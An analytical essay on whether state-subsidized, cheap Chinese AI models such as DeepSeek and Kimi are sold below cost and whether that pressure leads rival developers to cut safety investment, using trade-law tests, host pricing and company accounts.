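# How state-subsidized cheap AI models change the safety incentives of competing developers

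## Cheap AI models, state money and the question about safety

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI offer AI models that come close to the best American ones, usually at a much lower price, and they often publish the models for anyone to download. The Chinese AI industry also receives public money through investment funds, cheap credit and vouchers for computing time. Some observers conclude that the Chinese state is paying for the low prices. This raises the worry that other developers, losing customers to a rival that doesn't need to make a profit, might rush their own models to market or spend less on making them safe.

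The worry is plausible, but it combines several separate claims. A company can charge low prices because it is efficient or because private investors cover its losses, and its rivals can lose customers without cutting their safety budgets. A developer counts as state-linked if a government owns part of it, finances it, supplies it on favourable terms or can direct it, but such a link does not establish who pays for its low prices.

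### How developers build and sell a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers known as weights or parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The developer pays for training once per model, running chips for weeks or months to produce a fixed set of weights. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, costs money with every use. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) estimate in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, that serving a mass-market product takes ten to a hundred times as many computers as training it.

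Business customers mostly pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words, according to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024). Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for text the model generates than for text it receives.

Whether a token price covers "cost" depends on which costs are counted. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore 40 per cent. But the company's total expenses, including research computing and staff, were about $9.7 billion. Anthropic thus sold well above its inference cost but far below its full cost, and private investors rather than a government covered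 the difference.

American developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Open source also requires releasing code and information about training; James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse the two. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and charge for it. *China's AI competition strategy*, from the German research institute MERICS, notes that these hosts often take the profit on overseas traffic. The developer can still sell subscriptions and its own hosted version, and a company like Alibaba can rent out the cloud computers on which others run its free models.

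### What developers spend on safety

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that developers use to make a model less likely to cause harm. They test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, train it to refuse such requests, watch for misuse after release and study how to keep more capable systems under control. Time counts as investment because extra testing delays sales. Safety measures can also make a model slower, weaker or less useful, a loss that researchers call a safety tax.

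Outsiders can see very little of what developers spend on safety. Epoch AI divided the budgets of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, inference and staff, with no separate item for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog analysis from January 2026, instead measured safety's share of the companies' research output. It warned that this number is accurate but that its connection to the real question is doubtful. Research output does not capture a postponed launch, or the work of engineers who monitor a model once customers are using it.

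### Subsidy, dumping and predatory pricing

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. Grants, loans, share purchases, uncollected taxes and cheap goods or services can all qualify. A state fund that buys shares on the same terms as private investors contributes money but confers no benefit beyond what the market would, so the purchase is not a subsidy. Other countries may act against a subsidy, for instance with a countervailing duty (an import duty that cancels it), only if it is also "specific", which broadly means that the government reserves it for certain companies or industries. A tax credit that goes automatically to every firm meeting neutral criteria is not specific.

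A company dumps when it exports a product at a price below its "normal value", with or without government involvement. *Determining dumping and anti-dumping duties* (2025), from Britain's Trade Remedies Authority, defines normal value as the price in the exporter's home market or, where that price is unusable, the full cost of production plus overheads and a reasonable profit. WTO rules limit how governments may respond to dumping but do not forbid dumping itself, according to the WTO's *Anti-dumping* page.

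Below-cost pricing means selling for less than the cost of supply, though Anthropic's accounts show that "cost" is ambiguous. It is predatory under American competition law only in narrow circumstances. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires that the company price below its own costs as part of a strategy to eliminate competitors, and that the strategy have a dangerous probability of creating a monopoly in which the company can raise prices and recoup its losses. The agency considers such cases rare. They seem even less likely with open weights, since other hosts could keep offering the published model cheaply after its developer raised prices. A government that wants influence more than profit might not care about recouping its losses, but then its pricing would not be predatory in the antitrust sense.

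For example, suppose a developer's inference cost is $1 per million tokens and its full cost, including training and staff costs spread over its sales, is $2.

| What the developer does | Home price | Export price | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives free computing time from a ministry and charges everyone more than full cost | $3 | $3 | Subsidy only |
| Receives no state money and gives foreign customers a discount | $4 | $3 | Dumping only |
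| Uses private investors' money for a two-month launch offer | $1.50 | $1.50 | Below-cost pricing only |
| Uses profits from another business to undersell its home rivals until they close, then charges $6 | $0.50 | no exports | Predatory pricing, without subsidy or dumping |

Predatory pricing always involves selling below cost, so the separation is not perfect. The launch offer could also become dumping if it continued. British investigators can disregard below-cost home sales if they are substantial, have lasted for an extended period (normally a year, and at least six months), and offer no prospect of recovering the costs in a reasonable time. They can then compare the export price of $1.50 with the full cost of $2 plus a profit. A company could therefore be found to be dumping even if it charges the same low price in Shanghai and London.

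### From a Chinese price war to Kimi K3

In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best Doubao model at about ten US cents per million tokens, which it claimed was 99 per cent below the industry average. Lim reports that within days Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 per cent, Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses, and iFlytek joined in. These very low prices came from Chinese companies competing for Chinese customers, in a market where ChatGPT was not available.

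DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that the release persuaded investors a Chinese company could approach the frontier cheaply, and that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. On benchmarks that Moonshot published, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. K3 mattered because it came close to the best American models and turned open weights into a political dispute. AP (2026) reported that Chinese models were making inroads in the United States. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the US government in a joint letter to leave open-weight models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei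 says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not join them, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever wanting a ban. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and had noted that developers of closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. The warnings may still be right despite this commercial interest.

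### The claim as a chain

Those who fear subsidized AI often reason from other industries. The commentator bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, points to solar panels and electric vehicles, which, on this account, Chinese manufacturers sold with heavy subsidies and often at a loss until they dominated the world market. Seven US senators, Lawfare reports, have invoked the removal of Huawei equipment from American telephone networks in asking for scrutiny of Chinese models. Neither comparison says much about safety. To get from a cheap model to a more dangerous world, one needs five links:

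1. The developer sells its model below cost.
2. State money makes that possible.
3. Rival developers lose revenue or lose their lead.
4. They respond by racing, which means developing faster or less carefully than they would if nobody threatened to get ahead, or by cutting safety investment.
5. The total risk from AI rises.

Each step can fail separately. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier steps held, the chance of them all holding would be about 17 per cent.

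The developer's costs may be low enough for the price to cover them. If they are not, private money may cover the difference. The DeepSeek breakthrough, for example, came out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the Chinese party-state was involved.

The effect on rivals is easier to see in prices than in revenue. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would cut the prices of two models by 80 and 20 per cent and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls that growth disappointing and attributes it largely to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', especially OpenAI's. Cheaper tokens can also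 increase use, so a price cut is weak evidence of lost revenue.

A developer that loses money can cut things other than safety. Kotasthane and colleagues expect pressure on American companies' revenue to weaken their ability to pay for their next generation of models, which would slow the race. However, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will slow its frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. Anthropic seems to be under competitive pressure, although OpenAI and Google can create that pressure without Chinese competition.

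The total risk also doesn't have to follow the rivals' safety budgets. It might barely change if customers move only routine work to the cheap model. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, recommends this in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), comparing the use of frontier AI for everyday tasks to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. The risk might also rise even while every rival maintains its safety spending, if the cheap model is itself easier to misuse. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, fears that capable open models could help attackers weaponize viruses much faster than anyone could prepare a defence, and wants models tested before release to find out whether they can.

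The last three links do not depend on the first two. A rival that loses a customer to a cheaper model loses the same revenue whether the lower price comes from a subsidy or from good engineering. A duty that cancelled the subsidy would remove only the part of the pressure that the subsidy created.

### Why the models are cheap and open

The argument that state subsidies explain the low cost of Chinese models is weakest if Chinese developers are simply efficient. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, thinks they are. He estimates that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones spend on training and get models 90 to 95 per cent as capable, six to nine months later. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) gives a similar ratio. There are good reasons to expect some gap in spending. DeepSeek's design activates only a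 fraction of the model for each query, Chinese developers build on one another's published work, and Epoch AI argues that a company behind the frontier can skip many of the costly experiments that the leaders had to run. Headline figures are still misleading. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but final training runs are a small part of research computing in the companies that Epoch AI examined. Some of the saving may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this covertly with Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Anthropic bore part of the cost of Moonshot's K3, which is a serious grievance but not a state subsidy.

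Scarce chips are a more disputed explanation. Amit Kumar, writing in *The Hindu*, sees the open weights as a consequence of American export controls, because a developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide lets others run its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks scarcity makes publishing the weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea, pointing to idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers and to Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China and publishes the most models. Their argument works for Alibaba but less well for Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Scarcity explains the open weights better than the low prices, since a company short of chips has good reason to charge more.

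Domestic rivalry explains the low prices. In *AI for less* (Jiang 2026), analysts describe Chinese companies offering discounts to gain market share as the cost of service falls, much as they did in 2024. Kotasthane and colleagues count 820 language models registered with the Chinese regulator by early 2026. Wendy Chang of MERICS stresses the wish to spread adoption abroad, and says cheap tokens and open weights win market share even if profits do not come right away. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says free models make commercial sense because they create demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Companies could sell below cost for any of these reasons without state support.

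*Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes the strongest claim of state strategy. It treats open models as part of a coherent doctrine in which wide use of the models and their deployment in Chinese factories improve each other. Stanford HAI is more cautious and finds government support substantial but not the sole determinant of success. Kotasthane and colleagues add a third possibility. Chinese capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, the banks supply cheap capital, and companies overinvest until they have more capacity than they can sell at prices that cover their costs. On this account, the state pays for low prices without having planned them. Even if such credit is a subsidy, WTO rules would give other countries no grounds to act against it where every borrower can get it, because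 it would not be specific. A government fund that finances only chosen AI start-ups, on better terms than private investors offer, would be specific.

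## How to tell whether a model is sold below cost

Token prices are easy to look up, but they go out of date within weeks. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) compared prices for a million output tokens in July 2026. Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable, Moonshot $15 for Kimi K3, Z.ai $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic's price was 57 times DeepSeek's. It is now 10 to 20 times as high, mainly because DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Current prices are listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which has separate peak and off-peak rates, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) tracks prices for Kimi and for American models other than Claude.

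| Model | Developer | July 2026 | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anthropic | $50 | $40 (version 5.2) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | not yet released | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | not yet released | $20 from 1 December |
| Kimi | Moonshot | $15 (K3) | $10 (K3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | $3.96 peak, $1.98 off-peak |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.28 | $1.32 peak, $0.66 off-peak |
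| GLM | Z.ai | $4.40 (GLM-5.2) | about $0.44 (GLM-5.3-Flash) |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Muse Ember | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | not yet released | $0.50 |

The GLM-5.3-Flash figure is an inference from Z.ai's statement that the model costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2.

### Why a price gap does not prove dumping

Dumping depends on the exporter's own home price or costs, so the price gap between Anthropic's Fable and DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't prove it, though people often treat such gaps as proof. Prices can differ as much within one company. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna for $0.50 and GPT-6.2 Astra for $40, an 80-fold difference. Luna is also cheaper than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even at Flash's off-peak price, so if price gaps proved dumping, OpenAI would be dumping on DeepSeek.

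Token prices also exaggerate the difference in what customers pay, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its whole benchmark on each model, and Willison reproduces the costs. The run cost $3,658 with Kimi K3 and $5,324 with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's price per output token was more than three times Moonshot's, but the run cost only 46 per cent more. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, then at an introductory price of $10, the run cost $2,407, less than with Kimi K3.

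Comparing DeepSeek's home and export prices is the right approach, but it can mislead because DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours, which run from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time on weekdays. A programmer in Shanghai therefore pays $3.96 for most of the working day, while one in New York pays $1.98. DeepSeek offers both rates to everyone and says it wants to move work to less congested hours. An investigator who compared average prices by country might mistake this peak pricing for dumping.

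### Three cost tests

A proper test compares the price with the developer's own costs. The developer in the earlier example has an inference cost of $1 per million tokens and a full cost of $2. Suppose its other variable costs are 20 cents.

**The inference test** compares the price with the direct cost of computing. If the computing for a request costs $1 and the developer charges 90 cents, it loses 10 cents on every request. Efficiency cannot explain the loss, because the $1 already reflects any efficiency gains. Someone else must be covering the loss, perhaps investors, another part of the company or a government, but the test does not show who.

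**The variable-cost test** adds the other costs that grow with sales, such as payment fees, customer support and automated monitoring for misuse. At $1.10, the developer covers its computing costs but still loses money on each sale, so it must expect some later benefit, such as market share or a rival's exit. Competition law therefore relies mainly on this test. In AKZO (1991), the European Court of Justice treated a dominant company's prices below average variable cost as abusive, and those between average variable cost and average total cost as abusive only if they were part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In Brooke Group (1993), the US Supreme Court required proof of a price below "an appropriate measure" of cost but did not choose the measure. Lower courts have mostly used average variable cost.

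**The full-cost test** includes the costs of training, research, staff and overheads. A developer that charges $1.50 fails it because current sales do not cover all the costs of the business, which is true of most young technology companies. Under trade law, investigators use this standard when they cannot rely on prices in the exporter's home market. However, the WTO's anti-dumping rules cover goods, and access to a hosted model is probably a service, so for AI the test is more useful as a benchmark than as grounds for a trade case.

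Full cost also depends on how many tokens the developer expects to sell over the model's life. If a developer spends $100 million on a model and sells 50 trillion tokens, the spending adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens. At 500 trillion tokens, it adds 20 cents. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3-Flash handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days of an anonymous public trial, so either volume is possible. WTO rules require investigators to adjust for one-off costs that benefit current or future production, but nobody has settled how long a model's useful life is.

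When a developer publishes a model's weights, each download costs it almost nothing, so a price of zero roughly passes the inference and variable-cost tests. That price fails the full-cost test because it recovers none of the research cost.

A subsidized developer can pass all three tests, since free computing time lowers its measured costs. The search for a subsidy needs different evidence.

### What independent hosts charge

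Outsiders cannot see what DeepSeek or Moonshot spends on computing, but they can compare its prices with what other companies charge to run the same weights. These hosts pay for chips, electricity and staff, but not for the original training. Unless a host is selling at a loss, its price is an upper limit on its inference cost. The developer knows the model best and usually runs it at larger scale, so it should be able to match that cost. A developer that charges about as much as the hosts is therefore probably covering its inference cost, while one that charges far less than all of them may not be.

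Kimi K3 does not appear to be sold below inference cost, because Moonshot, its developer, charges more for it than four independent hosts do. At the model's low reasoning setting, Artificial Analysis put the cost of an average benchmark task at $2.37 through Moonshot, compared with $1.81 through the cloud company Nebius, $1.86 through Databricks, $1.93 through DigitalOcean and $1.94 through Fireworks. Moonshot could be selling K3 below inference cost only if its own costs were well above those of the four hosts, or if all four were losing money on it.

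DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably not sold below cost at its current price. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compares 22 offers of the August version on 3 October, with output prices from $1.48 to $4.95. Eight hosts charge exactly $3.96, evidently copying DeepSeek's peak price, so their own costs could be much lower. DeepSeek's off-peak rate also has an ordinary explanation, since another host gives the same discount for work that can wait. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists output at $3.96 for an immediate answer and $1.98 for one within 24 hours. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which measures whole tasks, puts DeepSeek at $1.77, just below Nebius at $1.85 and Novita at $1.86.

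The July price of $0.87 is harder to judge. DeepSeek had launched the model in April at $3.48, Willison noted, and then cut the price by 75 per cent. The cut was due to end on 31 May, but DeepSeek made it permanent, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent*. While the discount applied, TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* priced a monthly workload of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens at $91 from DeepSeek, $160 from Baidu, and $273 and $447 from the American hosts DeepInfra and Together. No other host came close to DeepSeek's price, but the supposedly permanent discount lasted less than three months. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". The increase doesn't show that the old price was below cost, because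 a company that had run out of chips would raise its price either way.

Later prices make $0.87 look less suspicious. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that on 11 October Baidu charged $0.34 per million output tokens for the April version and another host, StreamLake, charged $0.42, while most others charged at least $1.90. A well-run data centre may be able to cover its costs at $0.34, but eight days earlier Baidu had charged $3.96 for the August version, nearly twelve times as much. Two versions of the same model should cost about the same to run, so at least one of Baidu's prices has little to do with cost. A large company may use a cheap model to attract customers to its cloud, so one very low price is weak evidence of what the model costs to run, and similar prices from several unrelated hosts are much better evidence. Some hosts also compress the weights to save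 money, which makes their product slightly different.

On this evidence, DeepSeek may have sold V4-Pro below inference cost for a few months, but there is no good reason to think it does so now.

### A worked example

An analyst can also estimate inference cost from the price of chips. For illustration, suppose a host rents an eight-chip server at $3 per chip per hour, or $24 an hour, and the server produces 10,000 output tokens per second across all its users. Comparison sites usually publish the speed for one user instead of this total. If each user received 50 tokens per second, the server could serve 200 users at once.

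The server produces 10,000 × 3,600 = 36 million tokens in a fully busy hour, so each million tokens costs $24 ÷ 36 = $0.67. But servers are rarely fully busy. Li reports that the bank UBS estimates the industry uses about 40 to 50 per cent of its chip capacity, and leading Chinese providers more than 70 per cent. At 45 per cent the cost rises to $1.48, and at 70 per cent to $0.95.

| Output tokens per second | Cost per million at 45% use | Cost per million at 70% use |
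|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.48 | $0.95 |
| 5,000 | $2.96 | $1.90 |
| 2,500 | $5.93 | $3.81 |

DeepSeek's peak price of $3.96 covers the cost in five of these six cases, the off-peak price of $1.98 in three, and the old price of $0.87 in none. On these figures alone, DeepSeek appears to have sold below inference cost at the old price.

The table assigns the whole cost of the server to output tokens, but customers also pay for input. Suppose they send five input tokens for every output token, as in TokenMonopoly's workload. In July DeepSeek charged $0.435 per million tokens for new input, so each million output tokens would have brought in another $2.18, for a total of $3.05. That covers the cost in four of the six cases. If customers mostly send text that DeepSeek has already processed and stored, they pay much less for it, and the extra income could shrink to a few cents.

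The conclusion therefore depends on throughput, utilization and the mix of tokens, none of which outsiders know well. Anyone who claims that a model sells below inference cost should publish their assumptions about all three and check the result against what hosts charge.

### What lowers the real cost

Chinese developers have several ways to make inference cheap without subsidies. The most important is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The computation for each token is therefore closer to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Hosts with many users save the most, because the server must still hold all the weights in memory. UBS estimates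 that some Chinese models use between a few per cent and 10 per cent of their parameters at a time, compared with 15 to 30 per cent for some American ones.

Long documents are also expensive to process because each new token in an ordinary model attends to every earlier one, so the work grows quickly with the length of the text. Sparse attention restricts each token to a selection of earlier ones. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had developed a sparse attention method and that Z.ai and others had adopted it. Chinese developers also store weights in less precise number formats, which saves memory but can make a model worse if the precision is too low. American companies do this too, though Chan thinks it matters more to Chinese developers because they have fewer chips.

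Developers can also build smaller models. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion at a time, and Z.ai says it outperforms GLM-5.2. The company also says its inference cost per token fell by 80 per cent in the first half of 2026, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. If so, it could have cut its prices by three quarters and still improved its margin.

Distillation mainly saves research money, by sparing the developer some of the experiments and data collection that went into the stronger model, so the saving counts in the full-cost test. It affects inference cost only indirectly, by helping a smaller model reach a given quality. Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to DeepSeek and others. Chan calls these campaigns serious, but argues that copying can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations. Still, a developer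 might pass the full-cost test only because it copied a rival without permission.

### What hides the cost

Some costs are low only because someone else pays part of them. Electricity is the most familiar example, but probably a minor one. Gordon reports that power is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has invested in generation and transmission. Suppose a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, they use 15 cents of electricity an hour, which is 5 per cent of the $3 hourly rent in the example, so even free electricity could not explain a tenfold difference in price.

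The chips matter far more. A government that gives a developer free computing credits removes most of its inference cost. Support further up the supply chain is harder to see. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a Chinese company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. Yet Chan says that Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which lowers yields and raises the cost of each chip. Both can be right if the local chips are much weaker. The chipmakers may also be selling below their own cost with state help, in which case the developer's accounts would correctly record the price it paid, but that price would be less than the chips cost to make.

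Large companies can also hide losses without any state involvement. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can pay for AI with profits from online shopping, games and advertising. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The fall is mostly due to heavy investment, and it can't be used to work out what it costs Alibaba to produce a token from Qwen. Google and Meta present the same problem, because their advertising could cover almost any loss on a model.

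### What the accounts show

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax sell little besides AI and are listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts are the best evidence on Chinese costs. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million) and gross profit of 252 million yuan, a margin of 26 per cent. MiniMax's announcement of the same title (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million and a gross margin of 17.9 per cent. Both companies therefore pass the inference test on average, though individual products may fail it. UBS estimates similar margins, of 20 to 40 per cent, on Chinese developers' sales by the token.

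The trends are less clear. Z.ai's overall gross margin was 41 per cent in 2025, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026), so the company seems to have become much less profitable. But it used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, and now earns 86.5 per cent from its online platform. Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* reports that the platform's margin rose by about 25 percentage points in a year, to 24.6 per cent.

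MiniMax may have moved in the opposite direction. China Innovation Watch gives a margin of 69.4 per cent for its business services in the first nine months of 2025. Those services made up 63 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the old margin, they would have brought in gross profit equal to 44 per cent of total revenue, but MiniMax reported only 17.9 per cent for the whole company. Either its consumer products had begun to lose a lot of money or, more likely, its business margin had fallen sharply. Jiang reports that MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models in June, but that was too late in the half to explain much of the fall.

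MiniMax is a borderline case on the variable-cost test. Its gross profit was $20.8 million, and it spent $27.0 million on selling and distribution. MiniMax failed the test by about $6 million if all of that spending grew with sales, but passed if much of it was advertising meant to bring in future customers.

Both companies fail the full-cost test. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development, and its operating costs were 3.9 times its revenue. Z.ai spent three times its revenue on cost of sales and research alone. Reported losses are a poor measure of this shortfall because they can include items unrelated to selling AI. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but an adjusted loss of only $251 million, which excludes items such as changes in the value of investors' preferred shares.

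Anthropic also fails the full-cost test, because Epoch AI estimates that its total expenses in 2025 were 2.2 times its revenue. OpenAI has also lost money for years. MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East* quotes Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owns shares in both companies, as saying that gross margins had gone from "meaningfully negative" to a rumoured 50 to 60 per cent in 18 months. Gerstner has a reason to sound optimistic about the recent margins but little reason to exaggerate the earlier losses. If his account is right, leading American developers recently failed even the inference test, and private investors covered the losses.

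The Chinese developers lose more for each dollar they earn than American companies do, and Rhodium finds them far less profitable. This might reflect state-supported underpricing or, equally, their size, since research costs take up a larger share of revenue at a company with $100 million in sales than at one with billions. Anthropic's shortfall was much larger in absolute terms, at about $5 billion in 2025.

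A subsidized Chinese developer and an American one with patient shareholders can therefore both fail the full-cost test. Telling them apart requires knowing who covers the losses and on what terms. MiniMax says it met its cash needs in early 2026 mainly by raising finance, and its bank loans grew from $35.5 million to $133.6 million in six months. The shares it sold involve no subsidy if investors paid the market price. The loans, mostly unsecured and in yuan, would involve a subsidy if state banks made them on easier terms than a commercial lender would have offered.

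## How to trace the state support behind a developer

The size of MiniMax's bank loans is a poor measure of how much the state helped it, because any subsidy is only the extra interest that a commercial lender would have charged. Likewise, a state investment made on commercial terms is not a subsidy, even if it amounts to a billion yuan, and some subsidies involve no cash payment.

### The legal test

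Like the anti-dumping rules, the WTO's subsidy rules cover goods, so a trade case over token prices is unlikely. The subsidy rules are still useful for assessing state support because they separate four questions that people tend to merge in political arguments.

1. **Financial contribution.** Did the developer receive support such as a grant, a loan or tax relief? The rules also cover government purchases of goods, but do not mention purchases of services.
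2. **Public body.** Did a government or public body provide it? In a 2011 dispute between China and the United States, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a state-owned company counts only if it has or exercises governmental authority. The United States argues that government control is enough.
3. **Benefit.** Did the developer get better terms than the market would have offered? Investigators compare a share purchase with the usual practice of private investors, a loan with a commercial loan, and electricity or computing with the market price.
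4. **Specificity.** Did the government reserve the support for certain companies or industries?

Most of the dispute about Chinese AI is about benefit, which is also the hardest to observe.

### State shares in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion of that, according to Sun's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund with 60 billion yuan, put in about 980 million, or 1.9 per cent of the round, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

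The state fund received terms that other investors did not. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, reports that the fund bought its shares directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes and cannot sell for five years.

The fund seems to have paid about the same price per share as the other investors. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) gives the fund's stake as 0.28 per cent, which implies a valuation of 350 billion yuan for the whole company. 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026) puts the valuation at around 330 billion. DeepSeek therefore sold the government better shares than it sold Tencent, at roughly the same price. The fund's voting rights strengthened the state link, but giving the state better terms is the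 opposite of what one would expect from a subsidy.

In October DeepSeek raised far more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round. A Chinese summary of that report, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), gives the total as 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). State investors supplied about 27 per cent, up from 2 per cent in June. The national fund invested another 1 billion yuan:

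1 ÷ 105.5 = 0.95 per cent of the round

Over both rounds, the fund supplied about 1.3 per cent of the money.

Readers can check the 27 per cent against company records. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists the shares of 31 investors in the partnership that bought into DeepSeek. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57 per cent of this partnership, which implies that the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan in total. The missing billion matches the national fund's investment. The fund is not among the 31 investors, so it probably bought its shares directly again.

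| State investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate amount, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two investors linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | outside the partnership | 1.0 |
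| Total | | 28.7 (27% of the round) |

So most of the state money came from telephone companies, brokers and an insurer. Under the Appellate Body's definition, the national fund is the only clear public body in the table, and the public share of the round is about 1 per cent. The American definition could raise that share to as much as 27 per cent.

Even the larger figure might contain no subsidy, because if the state investors paid the market price, DeepSeek gave up shares worth as much as the money it received. China Mobile and the other state companies in the partnership invested on the same terms as Tencent, without votes. DeepSeek also had more willing investors than it wanted, so it had little need for the government to overpay. 杨 reports that it screened investors, refused to negotiate, and lost at least one state investor whose own rules forbade investing through such a structure.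 If the state investors did pay a fifth more than the shares were worth, the subsidy would be about 4.8 billion yuan ($0.7 billion), not 28.7 billion.

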